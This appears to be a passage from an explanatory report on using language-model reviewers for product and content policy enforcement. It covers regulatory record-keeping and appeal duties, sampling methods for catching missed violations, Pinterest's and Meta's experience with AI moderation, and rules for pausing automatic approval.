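Once a provider retires a model, its customers can no longer run it. If a program combined the model's findings, the company can still rerun the stored program on the stored findings and confirm that it gives the recorded verdict. A person can still check each finding against its quotation. A newer model can also review the old submission under the old policy, which tests whether the verdict was right but doesn't show why the old model reached it. The one-fact tests need the original model, so the company should run them before the provider retires it, at least for pending appeals and for clauses where a mistake would have serious consequences.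 A company that uses an open-weight model can avoid this deadline by archiving the model's parameters and the software that runs it, though reproducing the results exactly may also require the same type of hardware.

### Who must document decisions and give reasons

No law requires the whole of this record. The EU's Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store what users supply, and so applies to app stores and many advertising platforms. Under Article 17, a service that restricts an item because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms owes the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover:

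- the restriction, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision
- the legal or contractual ground, and why it applies
- whether automated means detected the item or played a part in the decision
- how the user can challenge the decision

The service must send the statement by the time the restriction takes effect. It doesn't have to send one if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the item is deceptive high-volume commercial content, which may cover some batches of near-identical ads. The rule's wording fits removing an app better than refusing to list one, so a cautious store would send a statement in both cases. A company that reviews its own features has no outside user to notify. It is doubtful whether an AI provider counts as a hosting service when it turns a customer away.

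The AI Act puts a different duty on the provider, broadly the company that sells an AI system under its own name. The Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including emotion recognition. Under Article 6(4), a provider that considers its listed system not to be high-risk must document that assessment before putting the system on the market, and give it to national authorities on request. The version of the call-centre tool that analyses only customers falls outside the Article 5 ban, but it is on this list. Its provider would struggle to claim that it isn't high-risk, because scoring individual callers' moods is probably profiling, and a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

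The 2026 amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also changed the registration requirement for these systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and a later Digital Policy Alert entry lists a postponed documentation duty. A compliance template based on the 2024 text therefore needs revision. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and these could change some assessments.

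The Act has no matching duty to document why a product falls outside Article 5, although that is what a prohibited-use review determines. Article 12 requires automatic logs for high-risk systems. A reviewer model that only screens products is not on the list of high-risk systems, so the logging duty would normally apply to the product under review, not the reviewer.

Meta has a stricter duty under a 2019 order by the US Federal Trade Commission, which covers Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the FTC, the company must review the privacy of every new or modified product, service or practice before launch, and document its decisions. Its compliance officers must report on these reviews every quarter to the chief executive and an independent assessor, and to the FTC on request. According to JD Supra, the assessments take place every two years for 20 years, and the assessor may not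 base conclusions on what management asserts. If Meta's system approved a product without storing evidence for each finding, the assessor would have little besides those assertions to review. The order applies only to Meta and concerns privacy, so it does not cover every kind of prohibited use.

AI providers owe the least to customers they turn away. The AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to share their acceptable use policies with the EU's AI Office and with firms that build on the models. It does not require them to enforce those policies, as Klyman notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers for the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. These findings are too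 old to show how many developers explain their enforcement now. Anthropic, for one, currently lists the sanctions it may impose.

### Notices that help, and appeals

A notice can give a true reason and still mislead the applicant. Arunkumar V describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States with too many assets and a suitable home of its own, either of which is enough for a refusal. One model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed it would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again.

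The call-centre firm could have the same experience. If the reviewer rejects the tool under both Article 5(1)(f) and Anthropic's policy but mentions only the voice analysis, the firm may switch to transcripts, which satisfies Article 5 and still breaks Anthropic's clause. A change works only if it removes at least one fact from every set of facts that would justify a rejection. Here, those sets are:

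- Article 5(1)(f): {infers emotions, uses biometric data, at work}
- Anthropic's clause: {infers emotions}

Switching to transcripts removes a fact from the Article 5 set alone. Dropping the emotion inference removes one from both.

Arunkumar V tested how well 20 models explained decisions made under seven sets of rules. A program checked whether changing the facts cited in each explanation could reverse the decision. When several reasons applied, the strongest commercial models cited enough facts to reverse it in 92% to 99% of cases, and the smallest open models in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. These rates are optimistic because an explanation only had to mention facts that could be changed, not state the right change. The models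 were also explaining decisions made by exact rules, so the study doesn't measure how well a model explains its own judgement.

A company should therefore list every failed clause in the notice and, before sending it, run the suggested change through the review. Asking a second model whether the notice is accurate isn't enough. In the same study, GPT-6 Luna's ratings of whether the reasons were true barely separated useful explanations from useless ones, but its ratings of whether acting on the reasons would work separated them almost perfectly. The notice should still omit signals that would help a dishonest applicant evade detection.

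Article 20 of the Digital Services Act sets minimum terms for appeals against online platforms' decisions, though most small firms are exempt. Users must be able to complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, which cannot depend on automated means alone, so rerunning the reviewer model and sending its second answer would not be enough. Article 21 also lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, although that body cannot impose a binding settlement.

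Other companies would do well to follow the same pattern. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal and have access to the full record. The applicant should have to say whether it disputes a fact, the reading of a clause or the refusal of an exception, because each needs different evidence. If the appeal succeeds on the reading of a clause, the company should search its records for other products it rejected on the same reading and reopen those cases without waiting for their owners to complain.

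### How long to keep records, and who may see them

A company should keep records for at least the time allowed for an appeal plus the time needed to decide it. It should keep records of approvals longer, while the product is on sale and for as long afterwards as a regulator or court could still act. Records of rejections are useful for comparison with resubmissions. Meta's assessor examines two years at a time, so records deleted after one year would be gone before the assessor saw them.

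The GDPR, however, allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as it needs them, and a call-centre submission may include recordings of real employees. The simplest precaution is to ask for recordings by actors. If recordings of real employees are unavoidable, the company can delete them once the appeal period ends and keep the findings and the hash.

Submissions also contain source code and unreleased plans. The log can refer to these files and leave the files themselves in a separate store that restricts access and records who opens each one. An applicant should be able to see its own submission, the findings and the reasons, but a precedent drawn from its case should not identify it to competitors. If an outside provider runs the reviewer model, the contract also has to limit how long the provider keeps the submissions.

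Once the company deletes a file, nobody can repeat the review from the company's own records. But if the applicant later produces a copy of the submission, the company can hash that copy and compare the result with the recorded hash to check whether it is the file the reviewer model received.

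## Checking the reviewer after launch

A gold-set result measures how well one model applied one version of a policy to the kinds of product that existed when experts collected the cases. The model, the policy and the kinds of product all change once the reviewer is in use, and so do the products it has already approved.

### What to screen and test again

| What changes | Example | Products to screen again | Repeat the gold-set test? |
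|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | Article 5 gained two prohibitions | Approved products that the new wording could cover | Yes, with new cases for the changed clause |
| The model, instructions or search index | The provider retires a model | Those that depended on a clause where the test finds a fault | Yes, before the change takes effect |
| The mix of submissions | Image generators become common | None, unless the test finds a fault | Yes, with cases of the new kind |
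| An approved product | A transcript tool starts accepting audio | That product and any connected to it | No |
| Nothing visible | A year passes | Those whose approval has expired | Yes, every quarter |

An image generator that a company approved in 2025 may have become illegal to sell on 2 December 2026, if the seller has no reasonable safeguards against fake intimate images. A program can search the stored findings for products that generate or edit images, video or audio and send only those back to the reviewer, so the company doesn't have to review every old approval again.

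Changes in the mix of submissions are easier to overlook because nobody at the company makes them. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of prohibited image generators and 95% of other prohibited products. If image generators make up a tenth of all violations, overall recall is 92.5%. If their share rises to half, recall falls to 82.5%, even though the model and policy haven't changed.

The company should require applicants with approved products to report any change to a fact that decided the verdict, such as the type of input, the possible outputs, the people the product analyses or the countries where it is on sale. A bug fix that doesn't change those facts needs no new review. Some applicants will forget to report a change or choose not to, so each approval should also have an expiry date, which should be earlier for clauses where a missed violation would do more harm.

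Rerunning a small, fixed part of the gold set every week would also reveal most large, unannounced changes that a provider makes to a model.

### Why a random sample finds almost nothing

In the earlier estimate for a queue of 10,000 submissions, 11 of the 9,538 approved products were prohibited. If experts recheck 500 of those approvals at random, they will find about 0.6 violations on average (500 × 11 / 9,538), and about 55% of the time they will find none.

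A clean sample is therefore little reassurance. If the experts check 500 approved products and find no violations, the approvals could still include up to about 55 missed violations, at 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 11, the experts would have to check about 2,270 products. At $200 each, that would cost roughly $450,000.

### Checking riskier approvals more often

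The same 500 checks find more violations if the company concentrates them on the riskier approvals and then corrects for having done so. Suppose it sorts the 9,538 approvals into 500 riskier products and 9,038 others, and checks 250 from each group. The company would not know the numbers in the second column:

| | Missed violations | Products | Checked | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
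| Riskier | 8 | 500 | 250 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Others | 3 | 9,038 | 250 | 0.1 | 36 |
| Total | 11 | 9,538 | 500 | 4.1 | |

Experts can now expect to find about four violations instead of 0.6. Each violation they find counts as one divided by the product's chance of selection. Riskier products had a one in two chance, so a violation in that group counts as two, while a violation in the other group counts as about 36. If the experts find four violations in the riskier group and none in the other, the estimate is 4 × 2 + 0 × 36 = 8 missed violations. Scaling up four violations in 500 products without these weights would give an estimate of 76.

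The weighted estimate would average 11, the true number, over many samples, but any single estimate is rough. Finding one missed violation among the other products would have raised it from 8 to 44, and finding none in a sample of 250 is still compatible with more than 100 missed violations in that group. The company can fix the products it finds immediately, but it should combine several quarters of checks before relying on the estimated total.

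The risk score should be higher when the applicant claimed an exception, when only the form supports a decisive fact, or when the product closely resembles a rejected one. These are better signs of risk than the reviewer's confidence, which should not be the only basis for the score because it may be highest for products whose descriptions misled the reviewer.

### How Pinterest measures what its enforcement misses

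Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used weighted sampling in daily production for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts breaking a given rule. Each post *j* receives a sampling weight

*w*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ(*s*ⱼ + *ε*)

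where *C*ⱼ is the number of views, *s*ⱼ a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and *ε* a small constant that gives every post some chance of selection. Dividing *w*ⱼ by the total of all the weights gives the probability *p*ⱼ of picking that post in any one draw. A language model then labels the selected posts, with *Y*ⱼ = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the estimate is

prevalence = Σ(*C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ) / Σ(*C*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ)

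The score affects which posts the model labels but not how it labels them. In a simulation where the risk score became much worse at separating violations from other posts, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, although its margin of error grew by 63%. In production, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high with the score as with sampling by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power favoured high scores too strongly and made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide, because a few low-scoring posts then had very large weights.

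A company that wants to know how many people its missed violations affect could replace views with users. If it wants the number of missed products, it can set every *C*ⱼ to 1.

Pinterest has a model do the labelling because it needs 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy. The model's mistakes matter a great deal when violations are rare. If *θ* is the true share of violations, *r* the model's recall and *f* the share of permitted items it wrongly flags, then

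measured share = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Suppose a second model rechecks all 9,538 approvals with a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted products. It will flag about 105 products, of which only about 10 are violations. The company could solve the equation for *θ*, but a small error in *f* would make the answer badly wrong. If it believed *f* was 0.9%, it would estimate 22 missed violations instead of 11, and at 1.1% it would estimate almost none. Having experts check all 105 flagged products is safer and, at $200 each, costs $21,000. The 90% recall is optimistic unless the second model has better evidence than the first, which missed these violations.

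### Pinterest's launch conditions and drift checks

Before Pinterest uses a model to measure the prevalence of content that violates a policy, policy experts label a gold set. Pinterest also compares the model's measurements with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and the differences must stay within limits set for that policy. After launch, people label a random part of each day's sample, selected by the same weighted method, and Pinterest periodically repeats the test on a refreshed gold set. When Pinterest updates the risk score, it runs the old and new versions side by side to confirm that they give the same prevalence.

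Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 within about 0.5%. Those averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives results for one policy in percentage points, relative to a single review by a trained person who was not a policy expert:

| | Recall | Share of permitted posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 |
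| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with the complete policy | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Majority of three model reviews | −5.0 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |

Switching from Gemini to Claude would have lowered recall by 18 points on the same policy. Newer models have since replaced these models, but a gap this large is a good reason to repeat the gold-set test whenever the model changes. Pinterest had also tuned its prompts for this policy to avoid wrongful flags, which distort the measurement of a rare event most. A product reviewer usually needs to avoid missed violations instead, so a company should not copy its measurement prompt into its reviewer.

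### Meta's automated moderation

Meta's move to automated moderation tests language models in live use on a much larger scale, but there is less published evidence about it. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, and that Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. The plan covers advertisements as well as posts, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

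In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare each AI system with its most experienced reviewers, deploy it only after it has consistently beaten current methods, and keep monitoring it afterwards. According to a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), the systems in Meta's latest tests made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing the rules, while finding 10% more actual violations.

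Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation systems often failed to understand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and made wrongful removals that users now find harder to reverse. One employee described "skeleton teams", and *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), insiders also complained that there were too few measures of the systems' performance, which Meta disputes.

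Some widely reported failures are weak evidence for either side. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and a day later blamed its network security systems. Neither explanation involves a language model misreading a post.

### Reconciling the two accounts

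Meta's averages and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of enforcement decisions wrong in every language, while a model gets 8% wrong in the languages that make up 90% of the work and 15% wrong in the rest. The model's overall error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, but users of the other languages see 50% more mistakes than before.

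Meta's regular reports are also too coarse to settle the matter. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta calculates precision by having people label a sample of the content it acted on, according to *Precision* (2025). That sample excludes violations that Meta left up, and a worldwide average can't show whether precision fell in one language. Averages over time can also hide brief problems. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period, but *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) still described Meta's rate of mistakes for the quarter as otherwise consistent.

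The measuring method can also change. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. The company planned to use AI to measure prevalence starting with its next report. In that report, it credited language models with reducing the same kind of content on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The reduction may well be real, but if Meta changed the measurement in the same period, some of it could come from the new method.

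To reconcile the accounts, Meta would have to publish both kinds of error for each policy and language, before and after the change. Experts would need to label the same sample of cases without knowing whether a person or a model had decided each one. Meta would also have to define its human baseline, because at Pinterest the majority vote of three people was noticeably better than one person's judgment. The results would need dates and model versions, because a test of one model is not evidence about another, and heise online reports that Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark.

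In March, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged Meta to publish test results across cultures and conflict zones and to run regular audits (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). The Board has since gained early, confidential access to Meta's system. In October, it was still inviting public advice on how to test and audit such systems (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

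### How far this applies to products

Error rates for posts do not carry over to products, because a submission may omit the decisive fact. Meta's figures suggest that product review is harder to automate. In the European Union in the first half of 2025, automated tools accounted for 81% of the ordinary posts that Facebook removed, but only 52% of the listings it removed from Marketplace, its section for buying and selling. For listings of services, the share was 9% (Meta, *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025)). These figures predate the new systems and do not measure how accurate the decisions were. But a product submission, like a listing for a service, reveals little about what the seller will do.

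The monitoring methods carry over better. A company can weight its samples, break down errors by clause and language, and test every new model in the same way, but it will have far fewer cases. Pinterest can typically detect a 5% to 6.5% change in prevalence from one week to the next, while a company with 200 submissions a week may need a year to notice that its missed violations have doubled.

### When to pause automatic approval

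Pausing means that people take over approvals while the reviewer model keeps running and recording its verdicts. A company should write the rules for this before launch, since a team under pressure to ship products will find reasons to wait. Meta promises to adjust its models quickly when problems arise, but its public account sets no threshold for stopping one. Suitable rules might be:

| Signal | What to pause | When to restart |
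|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the model, instructions or policy without a gold-set test | All automatic approvals | The new version passes |
| A repeat test has more misses than the company allowed in advance | Approvals that depend on the failed clause | The repaired version passes on fresh cases |
| Experts confirm a missed violation that could cause serious harm | Approvals that depend on that clause | Experts have found the cause and rechecked similar approvals |
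| The share of flagged products falls far below normal | All automatic approvals, until someone finds the cause | The cause is harmless or repaired |
| The system stops storing evidence for its findings | All automatic approvals | The records are complete again |

The fourth rule needs a numerical threshold. The model in the earlier example flags 4.6% of submissions, or about nine in a week with 200. If that rate has not changed, only about 0.4% of weeks will have two or fewer flags, so a company that pauses at that level would have a false alarm once every four or five years. A sudden rise in flags is less dangerous and calls for pausing any automatic rejections, but approvals can continue.

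Pinterest waits longer before acting on an alert. When prevalence shifts by more than the detectable amount, its system pages the person on call. The model then labels the same posts again, and experts check the posts that most influenced the result before Pinterest accepts the change as real. Pinterest can wait because the measurements do not themselves trigger enforcement. A product reviewer would keep approving products during the investigation, so the company should pause it before investigating any signal in the table.

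A pause also requires people to review the submissions. At $200 a review, reviewing 200 submissions costs $40,000 a week, while a pause limited to a clause that affects 5% of them costs $2,000. Wallace reports that during Brazil's election, Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. A company can make that kind of commitment only if it has kept enough trained reviewers, and a very small team could not take over a whole queue.

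Anyone who works on the reviews should be able to pause automatic approval immediately, without asking permission, because a mistaken pause takes only a few days of human review and a missed violation may do far more harm. Restarting should require signatures from the clause's owner and from someone who has seen the new test results, and neither should report to the team waiting to launch. If a company let product teams end a pause, as Meta lets them decide on manual review, the people with the most to gain from a quick approval would be making the decision. Before restarting, the clause's owner should also use the stored records to list every product approved since the fault began, and decide which ones to take off sale until someone reviews them again.
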